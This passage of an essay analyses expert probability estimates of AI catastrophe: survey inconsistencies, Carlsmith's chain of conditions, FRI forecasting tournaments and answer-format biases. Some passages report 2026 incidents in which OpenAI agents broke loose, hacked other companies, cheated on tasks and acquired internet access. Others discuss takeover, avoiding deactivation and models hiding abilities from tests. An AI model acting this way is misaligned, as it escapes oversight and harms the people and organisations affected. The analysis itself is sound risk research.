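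Earlier philosophers also thought that hope normally comes with fear. Spinoza thought it always does. Hume thought both feelings arise because the mind quickly alternates between picturing an uncertain event happening and picturing it not happening. Each picture brings joy or sorrow, and these feelings outlast the pictures and mix. People call the mixture hope when the joy is stronger and fear when the sorrow is stronger.

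Critics say that wanting something and thinking it possible is not enough for hope. Two researchers might want a good future equally and think it equally probable, yet one might hope for it while the other despairs. Luc Bovens adds that hopeful people picture the outcome they want, but people in despair can do that too. Andrew Chignell thinks the difference is that hopeful people focus on the outcome being possible, while despairing people focus on it being unlikely. Ariel Meirav thinks the difference depends on the person's attitude to whatever will decide the outcome. For AI, this would mean that the hopeful researcher thinks well of the companies and governments in charge and the despairing one does not. But people also hope under governments they consider unjust, so Meirav's proposal can't cover every case.

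The standard account also has trouble explaining how hope keeps people working when the odds are poor. Philip Pettit argues that a hopeful person acts as if the outcome they want will happen or has a good chance of happening, just as a cautious person acts as if the outcome they fear might well happen. Adrienne Martin objects that hopeful people don't usually pretend that the odds are better than they are. They accept the odds and consider them good enough to try. Martin's description fits the example respondent better, because they can work on AI safety without pretending that the chance of catastrophe is lower than 8%.

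Hope is rational only if the outcome is possible and the person has good grounds for thinking so. Some philosophers also require a minimum probability, which 65% would presumably meet. Hope also has a practical side, and Martin considers it rational as long as the activities it encourages serve the person's other rational aims. Moellendorf argues in *Hope and Reasons* that hope is permissible only when there are adequate reasons for it, and almost never required. So a colleague who writes down the same five numbers but feels no hope has made no mistake.

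Optimism in the sense of expecting a good outcome has to meet a stricter standard, because wanting something isn't evidence that it will happen. Schopenhauer complained that hope makes people think what they wish for is probable. The respondent's 65% is rational only if they would give the same figure with no career, investment or reputation at stake.

When the evidence does support both the 65% and the 8%, the same person can act on hope in some parts of their work and on fear in others. Hope can lead them to spend ten years on a safety technique that may fail, and fear can lead them to insist on an emergency shutdown procedure. The two conflict when both bear on the same decision, such as whether to release a model whose safety tests gave unclear results. Hope is self-defeating if it leads people to skip the tests, because skipping them makes the outcome they hope for less likely.

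### What would be inconsistent

Someone who expects AI to go well and gives catastrophe a several percent chance can still be incoherent, but only in some other pair of answers. They might, for example, give one kind of catastrophe a higher probability than catastrophe as a whole. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, so answers to AI Impacts' question about losing control should have been lower than answers to its broader question about AI advances. Yet 51% of the people asked the narrower question gave at least a 10% chance, against 47% of those asked the broader one. The two groups had 661 and 1,321 members, and chance alone would produce a gap of four points or more between random groups of that size roughly one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence of incoherence.

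Conditional and unconditional estimates can also be hard to reconcile. Suppose someone gives an extinction-level outcome an 8% chance if HLMI exists by 2100, gives HLMI a 50% chance of existing by then, and gives AI a 10% chance of causing such an outcome by 2100 overall. Futures with HLMI contribute 4 percentage points to the overall risk. The other 6 must come from futures without HLMI, so the risk in those futures would have to be 12%. These estimates are logically possible, but they imply the odd view that weaker AI is more dangerous than HLMI, which the person probably didn't intend.

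AI Impacts' averages have the same problem. The mean probability was 16.2% for extinction or disempowerment, on a question that didn't assume HLMI, and 9% for an extremely bad outcome, on a question that did. Respondents could coherently give both answers if they consider permanent disempowerment merely "on balance bad". Otherwise, it is hard to justify giving the higher probability when HLMI isn't assumed. But the two medians are equal, which suggests that the typical respondent may have been consistent.

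Grace and colleagues asked half of the respondents how likely HLMI was by certain years, and the other half in which year its probability would reach certain levels. Both sets of answers describe the same probability curve, so they should match, but the date at which HLMI had a 50% chance was 34 years away for the first half and 17 for the second.

The largest inconsistency in the survey concerns tasks and occupations. AI Impacts asked one group when HLMI, which covers every task, would be feasible. It asked another group when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions concerned feasibility, not adoption. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that all tasks could be automated by 2047, but didn't give the same chance for all occupations until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every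 occupation, and the chance for all occupations by 2047 should also be at least 50%. AI Impacts also found a gap of more than sixty years in its 2016 and 2022 surveys.

Grace and colleagues don't know why the forecast for occupations is so much later than the one for tasks. The occupations group first had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have drawn their attention to the hardest cases. Only the tasks group had to assume that science would continue without major negative disruption, but that assumption probably can't explain much of the gap. If the occupations forecast rises evenly from 10% in 2037 to 50% in 2116, it would be about 15% in 2047, when the tasks forecast is 50%. For the assumption to explain that difference, respondents would have to think a major disruption of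 science was at least 70% likely.

Separate groups answered the two questions, so the result doesn't show that any single researcher was inconsistent, and some of the gap may be response error. But AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so many of them would presumably have given incompatible dates if asked both questions in the same way. The gap affects any estimate of catastrophe by a given date. The example respondent's 6% chance of an extinction-level outcome by 2100 depended on a 75% chance that HLMI arrives in time. If thinking about occupations lowered the 75% to less than 50%, the 6% would fall below 4%.

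## Why an optimist arrives at several percent

Someone who expects AI to go well could still arrive at an 8% chance of an extinction-level outcome in several ways. They might be unsure which general picture of AI is right, multiply the chances of the steps a disaster would require, allow for mistakes in their own reasoning, or count on other people to react in time.

### Doubt between two pictures of AI

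Suppose a researcher gives 80% to a picture in which advanced AI is a fairly ordinary technology. Companies find its faults in testing and fix them, and the risk of an extinction-level outcome is 1%. The other 20% goes to a picture in which AI systems become agents with goals of their own and resist correction, and there the risk is 25%. The overall risk is the average of the two, weighted by credence:

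0.80 × 1% + 0.20 × 25% = 0.8% + 5% = 5.8%

This researcher thinks the safe picture is four times as likely as the dangerous one and could sincerely call AI fairly safe. But about 86% of their estimate of the total risk comes from the dangerous picture.

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, reasoned in much this way when AI Impacts interviewed him in 2019. The published summary, *Rohin Shah*, reports that he gave AI a 90% chance of being safe without additional intervention. That estimate relied on AI improving gradually. If it improved in a sudden leap instead, he put the chance of doom at 70%, though with far less confidence. These figures imply that he gave a sudden leap at most a one in seven chance, since anything higher would by itself push the total risk above 10%.

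An estimate built like this can change quickly. Suppose the researcher whose estimate is 5.8% learns that AI agents have broken out of a test environment, and thinks this was three times as likely to happen if the dangerous picture is right. The odds in favor of the safe picture fall from 4:1 to 4:3, so credence in the dangerous picture rises from 20% to 43%. The researcher's estimate of the risk under each picture stays the same, but the overall risk rises from 5.8% to 11.3%. Equally strong evidence for the safe picture would have lowered the overall risk to 2.8%.

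The weak point in this estimate is the 20% weight on the dangerous picture, since people can give a frightening future some weight just out of politeness to worried colleagues. The total depends heavily on that weight. At 2%, the overall risk would be only 1.5%. A good reason for a larger weight would be that well-informed people still believe the dangerous picture after hearing the case against it.

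### Why informed people still disagree

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an "adversarial collaboration", a joint project for people who disagree, with 11 AI risk sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

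The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.10% at the start and 0.12% at the end. The concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The definition covered only extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years, so a large and prosperous population living permanently under machine control would not have counted.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Forecasts about the next few years don't explain it either. Participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that AI systems could operate on their own and avoid deactivation. FRI calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points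 to about 21.5.

Most of the disagreement was about the longer term. The two groups disagreed about how soon AI will far exceed humans, how often it will develop dangerous goals, how hard it will be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group pointed out that the arrival of humans led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents, and was more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

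The two groups were much closer on a broader question, the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. The median sceptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. So the sceptics took the possibility of severe harm seriously, but doubted that AI would destroy humanity so completely and so soon. Some of them said they considered even 1% a high risk.

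A reader who can't tell which group is right might give the sceptics' estimate three times the weight of the other group's. The result is 0.75 × 0.12% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 5.1%. The project is no basis for those weights, though, because FRI chose the participants for their disagreement, not to represent the field.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted, and found a similar division between two clusters of beliefs, which Field calls "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that humans can always turn off a misbehaving system.

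The clusters are loose, however. Field's map of them includes correlations as low as 0.25, which means that one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in another. Many experts seem to hold parts of both views. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. That is roughly the attitude of an optimist who gives catastrophe a several percent chance.

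Field also found that the least concerned experts knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. As in AI Impacts' survey, knowledge could cause worry or result from it. Study doesn't always close the gap, since FRI's sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and finished at 0.12%.

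### Multiplying the steps to disaster

Another way to reach several percent is to list everything that would have to happen before a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, did this for AI systems that outperform the best humans at powerful tasks such as science or military strategy, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. The argument has six conditions, each with a credence that assumes the earlier ones hold:

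| Condition, by 2070 | Credence | Chance of everything so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
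| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith has reasons for hope at most steps. Safe systems may not be so much harder to build than unsafe ones, because testing should expose many faults, and the threat of regulation and lawsuits should make companies wary of systems they don't trust. Smaller accidents should also give warning before one that does a trillion dollars of damage. Humanity might recover even from that, since it is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The table gives an 8% chance that AI does damage on that scale and people then regain control, which is higher than the chance of catastrophe.

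However, Carlsmith expects some companies to be careless and others to copy them for fear of falling behind. Also, current training methods reward good behaviour but don't give developers direct control over what a system is trying to achieve.

Carlsmith assigns nearly half of the total probability to futures in which nobody can build these systems by 2070 or nobody has a strong incentive to. A reader in 2026 who considers the first two conditions practically met would get 9.9% by multiplying the remaining four numbers. Carlsmith's estimate had already risen to more than 10% by May 2022. Raising both of the 40% credences to 57%, which isn't a dramatic change, would double the original result.

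The main objection to long chains is that each extra step tends to lower the total, because people are reluctant to say they are nearly certain of anything. Someone who never goes above 90% for a single step will give an event at most a 73% chance if it is divided into three steps, and at most 53% if it is divided into six. Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple stage fallacy". People also struggle to imagine that the earlier steps have happened when they estimate the later ones. If powerful AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage despite everyone's efforts to prevent it, a 60% chance of recovery might seem generous.

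Carlsmith raises these problems too, and tries a version with only three conditions, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. But this is a weak check, because Carlsmith deliberately made the versions agree. Shortening the argument can also hide necessary conditions. And any such list leaves out disasters that happen in other ways, for which Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two.

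Carlsmith's result ranges from about 1% with optimistic values for every condition to about 40% with pessimistic ones. The chain of conditions is therefore more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling on a number.

### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Someone might go through Carlsmith's conditions, find good reasons to reject one of them, and conclude that the risk is 0.1%. They should still ask how likely it is that those reasons are wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, discuss this problem for risks such as asteroid impacts and particle-physics experiments. An expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the claim that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

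P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw. Suppose also that if the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall chance is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

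A flaw rate of one in a thousand is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also cite a finding that about 11% of statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors. Even a calculation without mistakes can fail because the model leaves out something important or the theory behind it is wrong.

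Arguments about future AI are much less secure than calculations about asteroids. If the person who arrived at 0.1% thinks there is a 20% chance their argument is unsound, and would put the risk at 20% if it were, their overall estimate is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 20%, or about 4.1%. They can therefore think their reassuring argument is probably right and still put the risk at several percent.

The correction can raise or lower an estimate. If someone's argument implies a 99% chance of doom, the same allowances lower that to 83%. Ord and colleagues say the correction matters little for estimates that are already moderately high, but they have in mind very reliable arguments, for which it might change 10% to 10.001%. With a less reliable argument, even a 5% estimate could move noticeably up or down. Carlsmith mentions two reasons an estimate might be too high. Detailed visions of the future usually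 turn out to be wrong, and most of Carlsmith's friends and colleagues already worry about AI.

This method requires a separate estimate of the risk if the argument fails, because a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't make the technology dangerous. In the example, 4 of the 4.1 percentage points depend on the person's view that AI would be 20% likely to cause a catastrophe if their argument were wrong. A sceptic who thinks technologies almost never wipe out a species might put that figure at 0.5%, for a total of 0.18%. The method therefore produces several percent only for people who would find AI fairly threatening without the argument that reassures them.

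Another independent argument for safety would also help. If each of two independent arguments has a 20% chance of being unsound, there is only a 4% chance that both are. But arguments about AI are often not independent. Two safety tests that assume a model isn't hiding its abilities would both fail if it is.

### Counting on people to react

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, gave a different reason for optimism on Lex Fridman's podcast in June 2025. He thought the underlying risk was fairly high, but expected that the more likely a catastrophe looked, the harder humanity would work to prevent it.

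If the example respondent puts the risk at 20% without strong precautions and at 4% with them, their 8% implies a 75% chance of such precautions, because 0.75 × 4% + 0.25 × 20% = 8%. But the chance of precautions depends partly on what people hear about the risk. Suppose, as a simple invented rule, that it is five times the risk the public believes in, up to 100%:

| Risk the public believes in | Chance of strong precautions | Actual risk |
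|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 4% |
| 11.1% | 56% | 11.1% |
| 8% | 40% | 13.6% |
| 4% | 20% | 16.8% |

If experts announce a 20% risk and everyone believes them, the risk falls to 4%, and the experts may look like alarmists. If they then announce 4%, people relax and the risk climbs to 16.8%. Only a forecast of 11.1% remains correct after everyone has heard it. The respondent's 8% would be right only if the public acted as though the risk were 15%, so publicising the 8% could make that estimate too low.

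FRI's adversarial collaboration includes a small example of this effect. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates during the project, and three of them said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

Expecting others to react was also central to AI Impacts' interviews with five researchers who were relatively optimistic about AI safety: Ernest Davis, Paul Christiano, Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Robin Hanson (Bergal 2020, *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*). All five thought AI would improve without sudden leaps. Shah expected AI systems to fail in minor ways before they could fail catastrophically, and expected researchers to learn from those failures instead of patching over them. Gleave thought that hundreds of times more people would work on the problem as it came closer.

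Christiano was also optimistic because catastrophe could be avoided in any of several ways. There might be no serious problem, a modest effort might solve it, or people might agree not to build dangerous systems. If these three possibilities were independent and each had an even chance of being true, there would be a 12.5% chance that none was. In the interview, Christiano estimated that AI risk reduced the expected value of the future by about 10%.

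Shah also thought that competition between companies was less dangerous than many people feared. A company that moves slightly faster gains slightly more power but also raises the chance that everyone dies, including its own staff, so each company should prefer caution. This reasoning holds only if the companies agree that the danger is real, and Shah said he would worry more if they didn't.

Bergal noticed that much of this reasoning was not technical. Whether researchers will fix a faulty system properly or just patch it and carry on depends on people and institutions, so economists or sociologists might be better at predicting it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, generally expected that faulty systems would just be patched.

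Events in 2026 support both sides to some extent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a post named after Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reviews that year's incidents. AI agents at OpenAI began breaking loose in May and were hacking other companies by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that things had been considerably worse. Shah was right that AI would fail in alarming ways before it could fail catastrophically, but the late and incomplete disclosure gives less support to the hope that developers will respond well.

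Christiano has since become much more worried. In the September 2026 *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He cited the recent incidents as evidence that AI agents might really undermine human control. He also said that the industry was not on track to make the risk acceptable, though OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it responded well.

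By November the one-year figure had gone up again. When Patel (2026, *Paul Christiano*) asked about the risk of an AI takeover within a year, Christiano said it looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and would be significantly higher if developers went full speed ahead. Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*) reports that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month.

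Christiano also gave superintelligence about a one in three chance of arriving within the year if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, these figures imply a takeover risk of more than 30% from building it at full speed. In 2019 Christiano saw several separate ways to avoid disaster. Now, according to Patel, Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

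Shah's views have changed less, at least up to the end of 2025. Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded that December, Shah still considered catastrophic misalignment plausible but unlikely, and still expected to notice problems in advance. The interview took place before the summer's incidents, so we can't tell from it how Shah would interpret them.

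Public warnings have drawn a reaction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged within days of Jacob Coxon announcing in September that he had left Anthropic over fears of human extinction. The heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown. But these calls reduce the risk only if somebody slows down, and Christiano's one-year estimate more than doubled over the next two months. Pichai's argument depends on people being frightened and also reacting effectively and in time.

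### Estimates near zero and near certainty

Several well-known people give estimates close to the example respondent's or somewhat higher. Scribner reports 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and about 20% from Elon Musk. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports more than 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

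Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, agrees that they are guesses but thinks doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". In a 2019 essay, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive because it helped their ancestors survive, and engineers have no need to build it into machines. This is mainly an objection to the third condition in Carlsmith's table. If that condition's credence were 1% instead of 40%, the final result would be 0.13%, about the same as the sceptics' estimate in FRI's project.

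Carlsmith answers that a machine capable of planning might seek power even without an instinct for domination, because power is useful for almost any goal. The agents that broke loose at OpenAI fit this account fairly well. Yudkowsky and colleagues describe them as coordinating to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. LeCun could still reply that this is far from taking over the world, and that engineers will correct the fault as they have corrected others.

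Yudkowsky and Soares reject the expectation that AI will go well. They argue in their book that if anyone builds superhuman AI with anything like current methods, everyone will probably die. Developers train these systems without designing their goals, so a system can behave well in training and still have goals they didn't intend. Once it is more capable than all of humanity, developers may not get a chance to try again.

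On this view, survival requires a long chain of conditions. If six things had to go right, each with an 80% chance given the ones before, humanity would have only a 26% chance of surviving. Carlsmith's method gives a low risk partly because it instead treats disaster as the outcome that requires every condition to hold.

Optimists reply, as Shah does, that developers can practise on weaker systems first. The remaining risk depends largely on whether the lessons still apply to a system strong enough to take over, and Shah accepts that there is some risk at that point. If Yudkowsky and Soares's argument implies a 99% risk, anyone who gives superhuman AI an 8% chance of ending in catastrophe can't give the argument more than about an 8% chance of being sound.

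But the argument applies only if someone builds superhuman AI, so a person could accept it completely and still put the overall chance of catastrophe at several percent because they are confident that governments will stop anyone from building it.

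## How far a stated five percent can be trusted

A researcher who writes 5% on a survey may have worked through an argument like Carlsmith's, or may have wanted to say "unlikely, but not impossible" and picked a small round number. AI Impacts' survey takes about 15 minutes and covers many other subjects, so quick answers are probably common. A quick answer can still be informative, but how informative depends on the errors people make when they turn a vague opinion into a number, and whether those errors push the number up or down.

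### Round numbers and "fifty-fifty"

Someone who thinks the risk is about 3% may write 5%, and someone who thinks it is about 7% may write 5% or 10%. These errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but errors near zero don't. A person with a credence of 0.01% who answers in whole percentages has to choose between 0%, which sounds like a claim that extinction is impossible, and 1%, which is a hundred times too high. AI Impacts accepts that many of its 0% and 1% answers may stand for tiny fractions of a percent. Correcting them would not change the median, because the middle respondent wrote 5%.

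Rounding also makes the median insensitive to small changes in opinion. If the researchers' unrounded median were anywhere between about 3% and 7%, the survey could still report 5%, so the unchanging 5% since 2016 doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same. Near a boundary between two round numbers, rounding instead makes a small difference look large. The median for AI Impacts' question about losing control of AI was 10%, double the 5% for its general extinction question, because four more people in a hundred were above the boundary between 5% and 10%.

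People seem to answer 50% too often when asked for a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, looked at surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer or smoking, in which suspiciously many people answered exactly 50%. The excess vanished when respondents could see a numbered scale instead of filling in a blank. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, explain that people often say "fifty-fifty" to mean that they don't know. They devised two ways to estimate how many 50s a visible scale would have prevented and to redistribute the excess, and applied them to experts' judgments about groundwater pollution. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, tested different answer formats on a national sample in the Netherlands because of the same problem.

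People answer AI Impacts' extinction questions by filling in a blank, so some who wrote 50% may have meant "no idea". Such answers raise the average for an unlikely event. If a tenth of the people who answered the general extinction question did this, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 12.4% and leave the median at 5%.

### Slips, lists and details

Random mistakes also raise small probabilities. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) showed that random error in the same underlying judgments can produce both the overconfidence seen in some experiments and the underconfidence seen in others. A credence near zero has far more room to err upwards than downwards. If 100 people all think a risk is 1%, ninety might write 1% while the other ten misread the question or answer carelessly and write numbers that average 50%. The mean answer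 would then be 5.9%, but the median would still be 1%, which is a good reason to prefer the median. However, the median does not correct an error that most people make in the same direction.

The list of answers can cause an error of that kind. The decision researchers Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that people dividing probability among listed outcomes tend to start from an even split and adjust too little. An even split is 20% each for AI Impacts' five outcomes, and 50% for a yes-or-no question about extinction. Both starting points pull a credence of a few percent upwards, and the effect is stronger for the yes-or-no question.

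AI Impacts' means fit this pattern, at 9% for the worst of five outcomes and 16.2% for the general extinction question. If one underlying credence had been mixed with an even split in both cases, the credence would be about 5.5% and the even split would have a weight of 24%:

0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 20% = 9%

0.76 × 5.5% + 0.24 × 50% = 16.2%

Two unknowns can always fit two numbers, so this isn't proof. Respondents also can't all share the bias equally, because anyone who gave the even split that much weight would answer the five-outcome question with at least 4.8%, and 42% of respondents gave less than 5%. Still, a bias of plausible size could explain the whole gap. Since the list has two good outcomes and two bad ones, the even split shouldn't favour optimists or pessimists. It would inflate the probabilities given to both extremes, and so increase the number of people who seem to combine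 high hopes with serious fears.

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler found that people usually give an event a higher total probability when somebody spells out its parts. For example, people think death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause is more likely than death from "natural causes", although the two are the same. This may be why AI Impacts' question about losing control, which reminds people of a particular way things could go wrong, got slightly higher answers than the broader one.

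### Percentages and "1 in X"

The most worrying evidence that answer formats affect estimates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). Alongside its 2022 tournament, FRI asked 912 college graduates about the same risks. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI, between the superforecasters' and the experts' figures. FRI then surveyed the same pool again, asking for answers in the form "1 in X" and giving ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). The median for AI-caused extinction was now 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower than 2%.

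Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, discussed the result in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). When FRI removed the lowest examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. Karger thinks they might be badly calibrated or might just mean that the risk is very small. If so, neither 2% nor 1 in 30 million is a precise estimate. The experiment also changed the examples and the format together, so it can't show which mattered more.

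Examples can improve an estimate, though. Karger asked Luisa Rodriguez, the interviewer, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then raised the guess to one in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer is around one in 50,000.

AI Impacts gives several reasons to doubt that a researcher who says 5% means something closer to one in a million. Someone who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. If 5% meant less than 1%, it would be hard to say what the many answers of 10% and 50% meant. And people who have thought a lot about the subject, and have had time to compare the risk with other rare events, don't give lower numbers.

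The superforecasters' estimates are better evidence. In the tournament, their median for AI-caused extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million, so they were willing to give tiny numbers. Their median for 2100 was 0.38%. The sceptics in FRI's adversarial collaboration ended at 0.12%, which is still 36,000 times 1 in 30 million. Carlsmith's conditions also make 1 in 30 million look odd, because anyone who accepts that companies can and will build powerful AI systems would have to give each of the four remaining conditions about a 1.4% chance to reach it.

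So the experiment is a strong reason to distrust percentages from people who have hardly considered the question, and a weaker reason to distrust percentages from experts. When Karger gave the interview, FRI had not yet tried the second format on experts or superforecasters.

### Complaints about the AI Impacts survey

Some of the researchers AI Impacts invited to take its survey think the questions encourage alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024) quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them tell respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will exist, which not every researcher believes. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey asks about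 extinction without specifying how it would happen.

Neither objection explains the 5%. The five-outcome question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, but the three extinction questions don't, and their medians are no lower. The extinction question that specifies a cause, losing control of AI, has the highest median of the three. AI Impacts also points out that half of its respondents answered questions about everyday dangers, such as misinformation and inequality, before seeing any mention of extinction.

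However, all four questions ask for a percentage. Their agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend much on whether the wording includes a time limit, a cause or the word "disempowerment". It doesn't show how the same researchers would answer in the form "1 in X", the format that greatly changed the public's answers.

Other critics were concerned about who funds the survey and who answers it. AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long worried about AI. AI Impacts replies that funding for such work is easy to find, and that it spends much of the money on paying respondents $50 each so that people without strong opinions will take part. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that the survey leaves out the main conferences on AI and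 ethics. Mitchell ignored the invitation and suspects that junior people are more likely to reply because they get less email.

The number of people who react as Dietterich did can be roughly estimated. AI Impacts says about 15% of those who look at the questions leave without answering any, which would be around 490 people, compared with the 2,778 who took part. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes a less than 5% chance, the median would fall just below 5%. That is a worst-case assumption about the survey's bias, since many of them presumably left because they were busy.

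More broadly, Dietterich doubts that most respondents analyze the risk carefully, and AI Impacts doesn't claim that they do. It calls the numbers rough estimates and says that more thorough analysis is often a better response than acting on the exact figures. But it thinks the numbers disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction.

### Four months of argument

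FRI designed the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to get more careful answers than a survey can. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on various global risks made private forecasts, then discussed them in teams and wrote out their reasons. FRI paid prizes for good explanations as well as accurate forecasts.

Nobody can be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction in 2100, so FRI used "reciprocal scoring" for questions about the years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and those who predicted the others' answers most accurately scored highest. The method assumes that people who think hard about a question tend to reach similar answers, so careful thought is the best way to predict what other careful people think.

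During the tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about 8 times the superforecasters', down from 12 times. Karger doesn't put much weight on the change, partly because events outside the tournament may have caused it. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) note in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that the experts also disagreed among themselves, with a quarter giving 0.25% or less and another quarter giving 12% or more.

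Months of discussion changed little, and participants who commented under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) partly blamed the format. They wrote to a dozen or so mostly anonymous teammates, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback. Karger describes exchanges in which one person cited a philosopher's estimate and a superforecaster answered that this was just an opinion.

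Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation: people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and they do so more freely when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. The overestimate is the stronger evidence of bias. The pattern in the forecasts is weak evidence, because someone who expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2050s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100.

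The people who were best at predicting others' forecasts gave lower estimates of the risk. The median for AI-caused extinction by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by this measure, and 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, who were only five people. Hadshar warns against reading too much into this, since the superforecasters did better overall only because they were better at predicting each other, and they are a small community whose members have discussed forecasts together a lot.

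Selection affects the tournament too. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19%. The 3% therefore comes from about 30 AI experts who were willing to spend months debating existential risk.

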